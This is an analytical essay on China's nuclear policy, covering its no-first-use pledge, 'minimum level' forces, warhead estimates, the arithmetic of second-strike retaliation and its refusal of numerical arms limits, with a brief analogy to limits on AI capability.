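# China's Minimum Deterrence and No-First-Use Doctrine as a Reason to Refuse Arms Control, and What It Suggests About Limits on AI

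## China's nuclear arsenal, its 1964 pledge and its refusal of numerical limits

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and has never accepted a treaty that limits how many it may own. Li Chijiang, its disarmament ambassador, restated that position to the disarmament committee of the United Nations General Assembly on 16 October 2026. He said China's nuclear forces were of a different order of magnitude from those of the United States and Russia, so asking China to join three-way disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible. According to *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026), an account of the speech by the state news agency Xinhua, he also repeated two older commitments. China pledges never to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances, known as the no-first-use pledge, and it keeps its forces at the "minimum level" its security requires.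 Analysts abroad often call this policy minimum deterrence, which means deterring nuclear attack with the smallest force that can still inflict unacceptable damage in reply, but Chinese officials keep to the phrase "minimum level".

Earlier the same day in Beijing, a reporter from the German agency DPA had asked the foreign ministry about Donald Trump's remark that the United States was consulting China and Russia on "denuclearisation". Meng's *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, gave almost the same answer as Li, though her last adjective was "impossible". Both officials kept the words "at this stage", so the refusal is conditional. Li came closer to stating the condition in a longer speech to the same committee, where he said that the countries with the largest arsenals have a special and prior responsibility to disarm and should make further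 deep and substantive cuts. The wording in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国裁军大使：核武国应公开承诺不寻求永远拥有核武* sets no number for those cuts. In April, at a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chinese delegation had more bluntly called the American proposal for multilateral talks a political show, meant to shift the duty to disarm away from the United States, according to Global Times' *China will not accept US' hypocritical approach* (2026).

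Five weeks after Li's speech, on 19 November, Xi Jinping, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set out no steps towards limiting their own arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual statement that it will not engage in arms control until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. This omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. Trump told Reuters on the flight home that an agreement to limit weapons would be very hard to achieve.

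### Threats, a decision and a test, 1950 to 1964

China began pursuing the bomb in response to American threats. During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other, China faced the threat of American nuclear attack. Wu Riqiang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that China's leaders, having faced those threats, decided in January 1955 to pursue nuclear weapons. The first of two crises over the Taiwan Strait was then under way. China faced American nuclear threats in that crisis and again in the second, in 1958. In 1969, when China already had the bomb, the Soviet Union also threatened it during fighting on their shared border.

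In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground tests. Those three countries had already been testing for years, while China was still preparing its first test, an open-air explosion that would have broken the treaty. According to Wu, the three governments tried to bring China into the treaty to keep it from getting the bomb, but they failed.

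China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, sixty-two years to the day before Li's speech. In a statement issued that day, the Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) said that American "nuclear blackmail" had forced it to develop the weapon. It called the 1963 treaty "a big fraud", an attempt by three nuclear powers to make their monopoly permanent while the United States went on testing underground. It said China aimed to break that monopoly and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It also said, less formally, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." The statement made the no-first-use pledge and proposed a world summit on banning nuclear weapons.

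This was a public justification, not a record of what Chinese leaders said to one another. But the complaint about the test ban outlasted the language about imperialism. Wu argues that Chinese officials learned from the test-ban years to expect the superpowers to do all the testing they need and then draft a treaty that stops everyone else. A government that has learned this will respond to any proposed limit by asking which countries have already finished the work it would restrict.

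### How many warheads

China does not publish the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. The most widely used estimates come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose researchers work from what they can observe of a country's forces and how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium they believe it has produced. In the table below, the 2015 figure is the one Wu cites from public assessments, and the rest are from SIPRI (2026).

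| | Usable warheads | Retired warheads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2015 | about 260 | no figure | about 260 |
| China, January 2025 | 600 | none or negligible | 600 |
| China, January 2026 | 620 | none or negligible | 620 |
| United States, January 2026 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia, January 2026 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |

The totals for the United States and Russia include retired warheads, which are slowly being dismantled. By total warheads, the American arsenal is about eight times the size of China's and the Russian one nearly nine times. Counting only usable warheads, the ratios fall to about six and seven. News reports often mix the two counts. One Reuters report gave 3,708 warheads for the United States, which is close to SIPRI's figure for usable ones, and 5,420 for Russia, which is the total including retired ones. A reader would conclude that Russia has almost 50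 percent more warheads than the United States, but it has only about a fifth more usable ones.

Other measures of the same forces give quite different results. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their missiles and had perhaps 34 deployed in January 2026. The United States had 1,770 deployed and Russia 1,796, each more than fifty times as many. However, Kristensen and Korda also estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (land-based missiles that can reach another continent) than either country. Li's phrase about orders of magnitude understates the gap in deployed warheads, slightly overstates the gap in usable ones, and does not hold for land-based launchers.

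China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2015, and SIPRI's researchers say that it is growing faster than any other country's. Tang (2026) reports in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* that the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number from 620, China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year, but SIPRI's estimates imply that it added only about 20 in 2025. These figures are so uncertain that one slow year proves little. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter of the present usable stockpile of either the United States or Russia, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

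### First strike, second strike and two kinds of arms control

The value of a given number of warheads depends on when a country plans to use them. A first strike is an attack that starts a nuclear war, and a second strike is the retaliation with whatever weapons survive. A counterforce attack targets the other side's nuclear weapons to reduce its ability to retaliate. Wu finds that plans under discussion in Washington include deploying more warheads to target China's new missile silos.

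A government that has promised not to use nuclear weapons first can count only on those that would survive an enemy's attack, so it has fewer usable weapons than a government with the same arsenal that is prepared to strike first. How many survive depends on how well they are hidden or protected and on how many warheads the attacker can spare for each. A small arsenal that is hard to find may therefore be safer than a larger one kept in the open. American and Chinese officials both say they want what specialists call strategic stability, a situation in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons.

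Arms control can restrict either weapons or the conduct of those who hold them. Governments can limit the number of weapons by freezing arsenals at their present size, cutting them all by the same share, or setting one ceiling for everybody. New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, set common ceilings, including one of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side. It expired in February 2026. Trump had not tried to negotiate a successor, and he turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, as Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts.

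Behavioural rules do not limit the number of weapons a state can have. The United States and the Soviet Union developed many such rules during the Cold War because each feared that the other might be about to attack, and that fear could have provoked an attack nobody wanted. They set up hotlines, launch notifications and crisis centres staffed around the clock, because leaders who can telephone each other and who receive notice of missile tests are less likely to attack out of mistaken fear. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first is also a behavioural rule, though a far more ambitious one.

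China refuses numerical limits, but its record on behavioural rules is mixed. Its diplomats ask the other nuclear powers for a treaty on no first use. China has an agreement with Russia on notifying missile launches, and its officials take part in occasional talks on nuclear doctrine with the other four nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, most recently in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

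China has almost nothing of the kind with the United States. The two governments met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile after notifying the United States and other countries. When the United States and several others complained the next month about how China handles such notices, Ambassador Li rejected any obligation to give them, replying that advance notice was a goodwill gesture and that China had never subscribed to the international code they were invoking (Global Times, *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'*, 2026).

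### Why refuse a number?

Chinese officials turn down arms control talks before anyone has proposed a number. This is puzzling, because a country that says it needs few weapons should find a limit on them easy to accept, and some limits might not require China to give up anything. *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who says China would probably stay under New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has.

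A suspicious reading is that China's "minimum level" means however many warheads it has at the time. The arsenal has grown from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 620 now, and Chinese officials have used the phrase throughout without announcing an end point. If China intends to keep building, it has an obvious reason to avoid a ceiling.

Wu offers a different explanation, that Chinese officials have come to see arms control as a tool the superpowers use to hold China back, and so put the ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others. He wants China to revise this belief and give more weight to reducing risks, which makes his account of it more credible than an official spokesman's would be. He also thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept that they share an interest with the United States in avoiding nuclear risks until they believe their forces can survive a first strike.

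On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that China answers his requests by saying, roughly, that it will stop building if he gives up 2,000 weapons. This suggests China might accept limits in exchange for American cuts, though Trump was paraphrasing another government's position and may have it badly wrong. If he is anywhere near right, China would be asking for a smaller gap rather than equality, because taking 2,000 weapons from the usable American stockpile would leave 1,700, still nearly three times what China has.

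The same puzzle would arise with any agreed limit on the capability of AI systems or the computing power used to build them. The countries asked to sign would start from unequal positions, and a government with weaker AI would have to decide whether the limit protected it or kept it behind. In the nuclear case, the answer depends largely on whether a few hundred warheads are enough to deter a country with several thousand.

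## How a small force is meant to deter

China's leaders long believed that a handful of warheads could deter a country with thousands. If a first strike destroys most of a country's nuclear weapons but a few survive and hit the attacker's cities, the attacker has probably lost more than it could gain from the war, no matter how many warheads it has left. A large arsenal protects its owner only if it can destroy the other side's weapons before anyone launches them.

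A small force can deter if some of it would survive an attack and the attacker regards the damage the surviving weapons could do as unacceptable. For about thirty years, China did surprisingly little to ensure that its weapons would survive.

### Three decades of vulnerability

Fravel and Medeiros (2010), two American specialists on Chinese security policy, tried to explain in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* why China kept its nuclear arsenal so small. By the estimates they use, China had about 75 warheads ten years after its first nuclear test and perhaps 151 by 1985, when the American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times larger.

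The force's poor condition was a bigger weakness than its small size. China kept most of its early missiles in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them up and fill them with liquid fuel before launch. An enemy could destroy them on the ground during this long preparation. The DF-5, the first Chinese missile able to reach Moscow or Washington, entered service only in the early 1980s. It sat in a fixed silo and was slow and dangerous to fuel, and China reportedly had just four of them by the early 1990s. Chinese bombers could reach no further than Japan or the Soviet Far East. China's only missile submarine made no deterrent patrols before its refit in the mid-1990s. China had no system to warn of incoming missiles, and its commanders relied mainly on radio links that a first strike could cut.

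China had no plan to make up for these weaknesses either. American and Soviet officers wrote detailed doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, partly to offset weaknesses in their conventional forces. China had announced its no-first-use pledge and its opposition to arms races in 1964, but its armed forces began serious work on nuclear strategy only in the mid-1980s. Fravel and Medeiros find this puzzling because standard theories of international politics predict that a state facing stronger nuclear enemies will work hard to make its deterrent credible. China faced two such enemies and had enough fissile material for a bigger arsenal.

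### What Mao, Zhou and Deng thought the weapons were for

Fravel and Medeiros's first explanation is that China's top leaders saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear threats. Fravel and Medeiros draw on party chronologies, memoirs and collected works, some of which had become available only in the decade before they wrote.

In 1950, during the Korean War, Mao Zedong said that China had no atomic bombs and could only let the United States strike if it chose to use its own. By 1956 he was saying that a country that did not want to be bullied needed the bomb. He never wanted many. A few months after China's first test, he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that a few would be fine, and asked, "What would we do with so many?" He reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb his cities.

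In 1955 Zhou Enlai, Mao's premier, thought that if several countries had atomic weapons, this might discourage their use, as it had with chemical weapons after the First World War. In 1970 he told a planning meeting that China did not need many atomic weapons, since it had no intention of intimidating anyone. He said it must have "a certain number of a certain quality and a certain variety", but did not specify the number, quality or variety.

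Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, gave the fullest account of how a small force would deter. He told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, "they themselves will also suffer some retaliation". Some retaliation is a much lower standard than the assured destruction that American and Soviet planners aimed for. Deng was less clear about when China would have enough weapons. In 1978 he told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack, but in 1981 he said that China would have more if others had more. Together, these remarks imply that China will stop at some point, but that its rivals could change that point by building more weapons themselves.

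General Zhang Aiping, who became defence minister in 1982, came closest to stating a military requirement. He said in 1981 that missiles had to survive a surprise attack and that crews had to be able to launch them sooner. Accuracy could wait, he said, and China should not measure itself against the enemy's numbers.

The military's own texts contain the same ideas. The 1987 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the first comprehensive book on strategy published by the Chinese armed forces since 1949, gave the nuclear forces only one kind of operation, a counterstrike after an enemy nuclear attack. It put survivability first and recommended more bases and mobile launchers, along with "appropriately increasing the number of missiles". Later manuals kept the counterstrike as the only operation and described it in more detail. These texts are better evidence than remarks to foreign visitors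 because officers study and train from them.

In this record, none of the leaders explained why a few warheads would be enough. Fravel and Medeiros infer from the consistency of the leaders' statements that they thought the threshold for unacceptable damage was low. The inference is fair, but Fravel and Medeiros describe their sources as scarce, and many are statements that the party chose to publish.

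### An army that was in no position to plan

Organisation and politics also held back the nuclear force, according to Fravel and Medeiros. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, China's military academies largely stopped working. The Academy of Military Sciences, the main centre for research on doctrine, had its staff cut from 1,000 to 300. The Second Artillery, as China's strategic missile force was then called, had no headquarters office for doctrine research until 1978. Before then, it was mainly weapons scientists who turned the general remarks of Mao and Deng into plans for particular missiles. Secrecy was so strict that many officers could not tell their families what they specialised in. In an army controlled by the Communist Party, nobody openly questioned Mao's views on strategy.

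Poverty is unlikely to fully explain why China's nuclear force stayed small. Fravel and Medeiros accept that it may have mattered early on and could have slowed the DF-5, which was large and complicated. But defence took between 14 and 26 percent of government spending from 1967 to 1982, and China could have mass-produced the shorter-range missiles it had already developed. It also developed a neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon that would have been useful against Soviet tank columns, but chose not to deploy it.

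The period after the mid-1990s is a better test, because by then the armed forces had money and trained strategists. They rewrote their doctrine for conventional war and went from a few hundred conventional missiles to as many as 1,500, but the nuclear force grew slowly and its doctrine barely changed. Some Chinese strategists argued for "limited deterrence", a force able to fight a nuclear war at several levels of escalation, but they lost the argument. If a lack of money and expertise had been the main reason the arsenal was small, it should have grown much faster once the armed forces had both. The leaders' beliefs therefore look like the more important cause, at least up to 2010.

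However, conditions in those years favoured restraint. Niu (2025) recalls in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security* that relations with the United States were stable in the early 2000s and that Chinese scholars could still argue openly over whether to build more nuclear weapons. One of them, Shi Yinhong, had proposed in 2000 that China let the United States build its missile defences and not respond with a massive increase in its own arsenal. The decade was fairly calm, so the beliefs behind China's restraint had not yet been tested under the most difficult conditions.

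### Minimum deterrence, assured retaliation and resisting coercion

Scholars disagree about what to call this strategy, and the names reflect different assumptions about how many weapons it requires. Minimum deterrence was the usual label for China's policy when Fravel and Medeiros wrote, but they prefer assured retaliation, which means having the fewest weapons that make a second strike credible.

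The older label, minimum deterrence, is open to two objections. It usually implies aiming only at cities, but Chinese manuals also list military bases, transport networks and even nuclear forces as targets for a counterstrike. It also suggests that a government has settled on a particular size of force, which China has never done.

Many Chinese writers objected to the word "deterrence" itself. The Chinese term, *weishe*, combines characters for military might and intimidation, so it sounds like bullying. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), American experts generally think of nuclear deterrence as defensive while Chinese experts criticise it as offensive, which has caused confusion whenever the two sides meet. The Chinese government publicly opposed nuclear deterrence until 1996, although China had by then practised it for about three decades.

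Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, describes China's strategy as countering nuclear coercion, a position that the Carnegie Endowment (2016) treats as a separate school of thought. The difference from deterrence is partly one of translation, but it also changes what the weapons are for. A nuclear power can use its arsenal without firing it, by making demands of a country that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Mao complained in 1954 that the imperialists asked how many atomic bombs China had and then came to bully it. In Li's view, a small force allows Chinese leaders to refuse such demands, because a country that carried out its threat would risk retaliation.

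Wu disputes the word "assured". He modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and concludes in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) that in every case China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. He argues that China relied on first-strike uncertainty, meaning that an attacker could never be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he adds that this doubt has to be large enough to deter. It was evidently too small to prevent the Soviet threats of 1969. In Wu's account, the superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile, in the mid-1970s.

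Other Chinese scholars qualify the term "minimum deterrence". Chu Shulong and Rong Yu call the strategy "dynamic minimum deterrence", which implies that the minimum can change. Yun rejects both "minimum" and "limited", arguing that Chinese doctrine calls for a sufficient force and sets no numerical threshold. These scholars disagree about how certain retaliation has to be, but none ties the strategy to a fixed number of warheads.

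### The arithmetic of retaliation

A short formula shows why a fixed number is hard to give. The number of warheads that a country can expect to land in a second strike is

E = N × s × r − D

where N is the number of warheads it has before the attack, s is the share that survives, r is the share of survivors that work as intended, and D is the number that the enemy's defences stop. Take 200 warheads, of which a tenth survive and four-fifths of those work, against an enemy with no defences. Then E is 200 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 16. These values are only illustrative, since the real ones are secret and no government can be sure even of its own.

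Doubling the arsenal to 400 warheads raises E to 32. Doubling the share that survives, from a tenth to a fifth, has the same effect and requires no new warheads. The rival's stockpile affects E only through s, so a country can reach any given E without matching the rival's numbers.

China's modernisation up to 2010 mostly aimed to raise s and r. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert recalls that in the 1980s China had to depend on "quantitative ambiguity". It kept the size of its arsenal secret, so an attacker could not know whether it had found every weapon. As American surveillance improved, this was no longer enough, and China developed submarines and mobile land-based missiles that are harder to find. Replacing liquid fuel with solid fuel also made the missiles more reliable and faster to launch.

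China has also accepted a lower survival rate (s) for its missiles than it could have had. Keeping them on high alert would help more of them escape an attack, but it would also raise the risk of an accidental launch. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that China kept its alert level low for this reason. In the Belfer Center seminar *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu argued that China puts political control of its weapons ahead of their survival.

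Chinese experts agree less about how large E has to be than about any other part of the theory. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, note that Wu thinks first-strike uncertainty is still enough. Some of the Chinese experts they interviewed thought that China now needed more. One wanted American leaders to be certain that China could hit the United States, another thought that China would aim to land more than one weapon, and a third thought that at least ten missiles would have to penetrate American defences. With the illustrative values above, China would need about 13 warheads for an average of one to arrive, and 125 for an average of ten.

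Averages can mislead, though. In the mid-1990s China had about twenty missiles able to reach the continental United States. With the same values and one warhead per missile, an average of 1.6 warheads would arrive. If each missile's fate were independent, the chance of at least one arriving would be about 81 percent. With the four missiles China had a few years earlier, the chance would have been only 28 percent. Believers in first-strike uncertainty and those who want something closer to certainty disagree about whether a 28 percent chance of losing a city deters anyone.

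It is also generous to assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. Missiles share bases and communications, so an attacker with one good piece of intelligence might destroy many at once. In an extreme case, there might be a 10 percent chance that all 200 warheads survive and a 90 percent chance that none do. An average of 16 warheads would still arrive, but the attacker would now have a 90 percent chance of escaping unharmed.

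China cannot decide alone how large a force is enough to deter the United States. The expert writing for Brookings says that only the United States can answer whether the threat of limited Chinese retaliation deters it. He thinks the two countries could have a stable relationship with very unequal arsenals if Americans accepted that they were vulnerable and stopped trying to reduce the damage China could do. American officials have not agreed to this, and some fear that a China safe from nuclear attack would use its conventional forces more boldly.

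Suppose a rival's new satellites find more of China's mobile missiles and s falls from 0.1 to 0.05. E drops from 16 to 8, although nobody has built a nuclear weapon. To get back to 16, China must either hide its missiles better or expand its arsenal to 400 warheads. A treaty that held it to 200 would prohibit that expansion without restricting the satellites. A government with this strategy can therefore be content with far fewer weapons than its rival and still refuse to promise never to build more.

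Chinese military writers have defended that freedom openly. Chan reported in the South China Morning Post that a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, said China already had enough nuclear weapons to prevent "bullying" but still had to respond to changes in American strategy. The commentary also gave maintaining China's status as a great power as a reason to build up, which is unrelated to how many warheads survive a first strike.

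The same arithmetic can justify almost any arsenal. If cautious planners assume only 2 percent of the force would survive, they need 1,000 warheads to land the same 16. Outsiders cannot check that assumption, so they have trouble telling a government worried about its force's survival from one that simply wants more weapons.

### Precision weapons and missile defence

By 2015 the United States was improving its military in ways that had little to do with warhead numbers. Cunningham and Fravel asked whether this would lead China to change its strategy. They read Chinese military textbooks and more than sixty articles from a military journal, and in 2014 they interviewed civilian and military experts in Beijing. They could not interview planners or operators from the missile force, which limits what the study can show about actual war plans.

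Missile defence worried these experts most. The United States said its interceptors and radars in East Asia were there because of North Korea. Most of those interviewed thought the system was far larger than the North Korean threat required, and feared it could stop the few Chinese missiles left after a first strike.

The experts were divided about conventional prompt global strike, an American programme to develop non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets at short notice. Most doubted that it could disarm China, because even a fast and accurate weapon can't hit a mobile missile that hasn't been found. A minority thought that American leaders might be more willing to attack Chinese nuclear forces with conventional weapons, gambling that China would not retaliate with nuclear ones. One expert imagined the United States destroying nuclear missiles a few at a time and claiming each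 time to have mistaken them for conventional ones. The experts worried most about these technologies being used together, with better surveillance to find the missiles, precision weapons to destroy most of them, and interceptors to shoot down the rest.

Cunningham and Fravel predicted that China would keep its strategy but change how it carried it out. It would make its missiles harder to find and intercept, and leave some doubt about how it would respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. It would also build more missiles, though not many. About forty could reach the continental United States at the time, and of the estimates they heard, Cunningham and Fravel found growth to 100 or 200 more plausible. Their main reason was that Chinese leaders still saw nuclear weapons as useful only against nuclear attack and coercion. Many of the experts they consulted also said that China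 had learned from the Cold War to stay out of arms races. Five years earlier, Fravel and Medeiros had likewise seen little evidence that China planned to have more than 500 warheads.

The forecast numbers were much too low. China now has about 620 warheads, by SIPRI's estimate, and more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The range of opinion that Cunningham and Fravel found in Beijing has also narrowed. Niu writes that as relations with the United States worsened towards 2020, the debate over restraint died out and only calls for a larger force could be heard.

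The analysts whom Cunningham and Fravel sought to rebut now look more accurate about the size of China's arsenal. Austin Long and Brendan Green had written that if China behaved like earlier rising powers, it would not accept decisive nuclear inferiority forever. But the formula also gives a larger N when s falls or D rises, so growth alone cannot show whether China has abandoned assured retaliation.

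Fravel and Medeiros suggested watching for two other signs. The first was nuclear warheads on China's newer medium-range and cruise missiles, beyond those replacing old ones, which might mean that China was preparing to use nuclear weapons for particular military purposes. The second was several warheads on each silo-based missile. Such missiles are useful for a first strike, and they are also tempting targets because one hit can destroy several warheads. This second change had begun by 2015. Cunningham and Fravel reported estimates that about ten of China's twenty DF-5s could carry three warheads each, and they interpreted the change as a way to get through American missile defences.

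## The no-first-use pledge as an alternative to counting weapons

China has pledged since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, but it has never told other governments how many warheads it needs. Its officials cite the pledge when asked about the size of the arsenal, and they have urged the other nuclear powers for decades to make the same promise.

### From a ban on the bomb to a promise about its use

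The pledge grew out of a broader proposal. On 31 July 1963, six days after negotiators concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty, China's government called for a conference of the heads of government of every country. Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to the other governments on 2 August, and Peking Review (1963), an official Chinese weekly in English, printed his letter. Under the proposal, all countries would promise not to use, make, test, stockpile or trade nuclear weapons, and would destroy existing ones. As first measures, governments would close all military bases on foreign soil and set up nuclear-free zones, including one covering the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. They would also stop trading in the weapons and the data needed to make them, and end all tests, including underground ones.

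Other countries would have made most of the concessions, since China had no nuclear weapons to destroy. China's one concession would have been on testing, because it was preparing a test of its own. But Chinese leaders probably risked little by offering to give up testing, as neither superpower was likely to surrender its weapons and foreign bases.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, presents the October 1964 statement as a reaffirmation of the 1963 position. The final aim was the same, but an end to testing was no longer among the first steps. China now proposed that the nuclear powers, and countries about to become nuclear powers, begin by promising not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or each other. China had just carried out its first test, and a promise about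 use would leave it free to carry out more.

In the statement, "nuclear blackmail" meant American threats against countries that could not reply in kind. The government argued that such threats would be much less effective once America's opponents also had the bomb, and that a complete ban would then become more likely. The pledge is consistent with this reasoning, because a country that wants the bomb only to counter other countries' threats has no need to use it first. The government also treated non-use as a test of sincerity, asking why countries without the bomb should believe in the peaceful aims of countries that had huge numbers of bombs and would not even promise not to use them. It proposed no numerical limit other than zero, and no way to verify a limit.

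China promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but proposed that all countries promise not to use them at all. If every country keeps its word, the two promises have the same result, since no country can retaliate until another has attacked. They differ once a country breaks its promise, because no first use still permits retaliation. According to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, edited by Li Bin and Tong Zhao, China later proposed that each nuclear power adopt no first use while they negotiated a full agreement on non-use.

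### The search for a mutual pledge

China first spoke on disarmament at the United Nations General Assembly in 1971, the year it took over the Chinese seat from Taiwan. Nancy Gallagher's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) recounts that Chinese delegates said the two countries with the most nuclear weapons should disarm first, starting with unconditional no-first-use pledges. In 1982, China again asked all the nuclear powers for a pledge, and proposed that the superpowers halve their arsenals before China stopped building its own.

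The Soviet Union did make a no-first-use pledge that year. However, Gallagher writes that it did not change its war plans and training to match, and that American officials trusted the Soviet pledge no more than the Chinese one. Russia dropped the pledge in November 1993. In September 1994, Russia and China promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.

In January 1994 China sent a draft treaty on mutual no first use to the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Chinese official papers often mention this draft, but William Alberque notes in a 2025 paper for Pacific Forum, an American research institute, that China never published the text, so it is impossible to tell whether China was offering any way to check compliance. China and the United States declared in 1998 that they would not target nuclear weapons at each other, and all five powers made a similar declaration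 in 2000, but neither declaration restricted first use.

China finally published treaty language in July 2024, in a working paper for an NPT preparatory meeting. The Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) contains a preamble and a few short draft elements, offered as a basis for discussion. Each party would undertake not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against another party "at any time and under any circumstances", and to support a separate treaty protecting non-nuclear countries. The treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, but a party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

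The draft elements do not provide for inspections or data exchange, and they do not define first use. They borrow the NPT's withdrawal language but omit its requirement of three months' notice. As drafted, a government could withdraw at the start of a war and use a nuclear weapon the same day without breaking the treaty. A full text might close this gap. The ministry also said it would accept a joint political statement instead, which would be easier to agree on than a treaty and even easier to abandon.

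In April 2026 China asked the NPT review conference to endorse a mutual no-first-use pledge. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) called the pledge part of a "logical first step" towards carrying out the five leaders' 2022 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. The conference ended without agreeing on a final document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

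### Why a pledge might make a ceiling unnecessary

The fullest recent official account of the policy is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025. In its nuclear chapter, the government calls China's nuclear policy the most stable, consistent and predictable of any nuclear-weapon state, and describes this as its greatest contribution to nuclear arms control. It says China never has engaged and never will engage in a nuclear arms race over spending, quantity or scale. As signs of restraint, it mentions that China has carried out the fewest nuclear tests of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and has closed weapons facilities in Chongqing and Qinghai, though neither fact has much bearing on how many warheads China is building now.

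The argument for a pledge over a ceiling is spread across China's official texts. They say that China will use nuclear weapons only to answer a nuclear attack. It therefore needs only enough weapons to survive such an attack and retaliate, which may be far fewer than its enemy has. Because China has no reason to match anyone's numbers, the argument goes, it is not in an arms race that a ceiling could stop. The danger comes from countries that keep the option of using nuclear weapons first, so arms control should restrict first use. If all five nuclear-weapon states gave it up, their weapons would serve only to deter one another's, and they would need fewer of them.

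This argument is right that a second strike does not require parity, but it does not follow that there is nothing to limit. A country may need a larger force to preserve its ability to retaliate, and the other side may react to that growth. Both can keep building in this way without either wanting equal numbers. Chinese officials can deny that China is racing because they define a race as a competition over quantity and spending, but most people would also call it a race when each side builds because the other has.

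The pledge therefore explains why China can accept a smaller arsenal, but not why it refuses any ceiling. China's wish to stay free to respond to American technology better explains that refusal.

Chinese officials do not object to counting weapons in general. In the white paper, the government asks the countries with the largest arsenals to make drastic cuts in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding manner", and says all nuclear-weapon states should join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe". For now, then, China wants inspectors to count American and Russian weapons, while it offers its own restraint as a matter of policy.

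### Openness about intentions

China also offers the pledge as a form of openness, where other countries publish figures. In the white paper, the government says that openness about intentions and policies has the most practical value at present, and that the no-first-use policy is the most practical measure of openness. It adds that it has published two white papers on arms control and ten on national defence since 1995. Li Chijiang made the same claim about the policy at the United Nations in October 2026. According to Xinhua, he said that the policy had not changed and would not change.

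The argument for a pledge has some merit, because a warhead count alone does not show whether a country plans to strike first or only to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union went on fearing attack long after they began exchanging figures. But a government can change its intentions quickly, while new missiles take years to build. Unlike a pledge, a reliable count puts an upper bound on the damage a country could do if its intentions turned out to be bad.

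A no-first-use pledge also provides different information from a weapons count. In March 2026 American officials alleged that China had carried out nuclear tests. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to fulfill responsibility for nuclear disarmament* (2026) reports that Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, dismissed the allegations as groundless smears. He then cited the no-first-use policy and China's commitment to keep its nuclear forces at the "minimum level", but a country could keep both commitments and still have tested a weapon.

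Gallagher, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, thinks Americans misread China when they treat such answers as evasion. In her account, China has historically valued broad declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while the United States has wanted specific limits on capabilities, detailed verification and openness about operations. Each approach follows from a coherent view of security. American strategists tend to rank military strength above other kinds of power, so they watch relative numbers closely. Chinese strategists treat military, economic and political strength as one whole, so they care more about principles for when a country may use nuclear weapons and less about the exact balance of forces.

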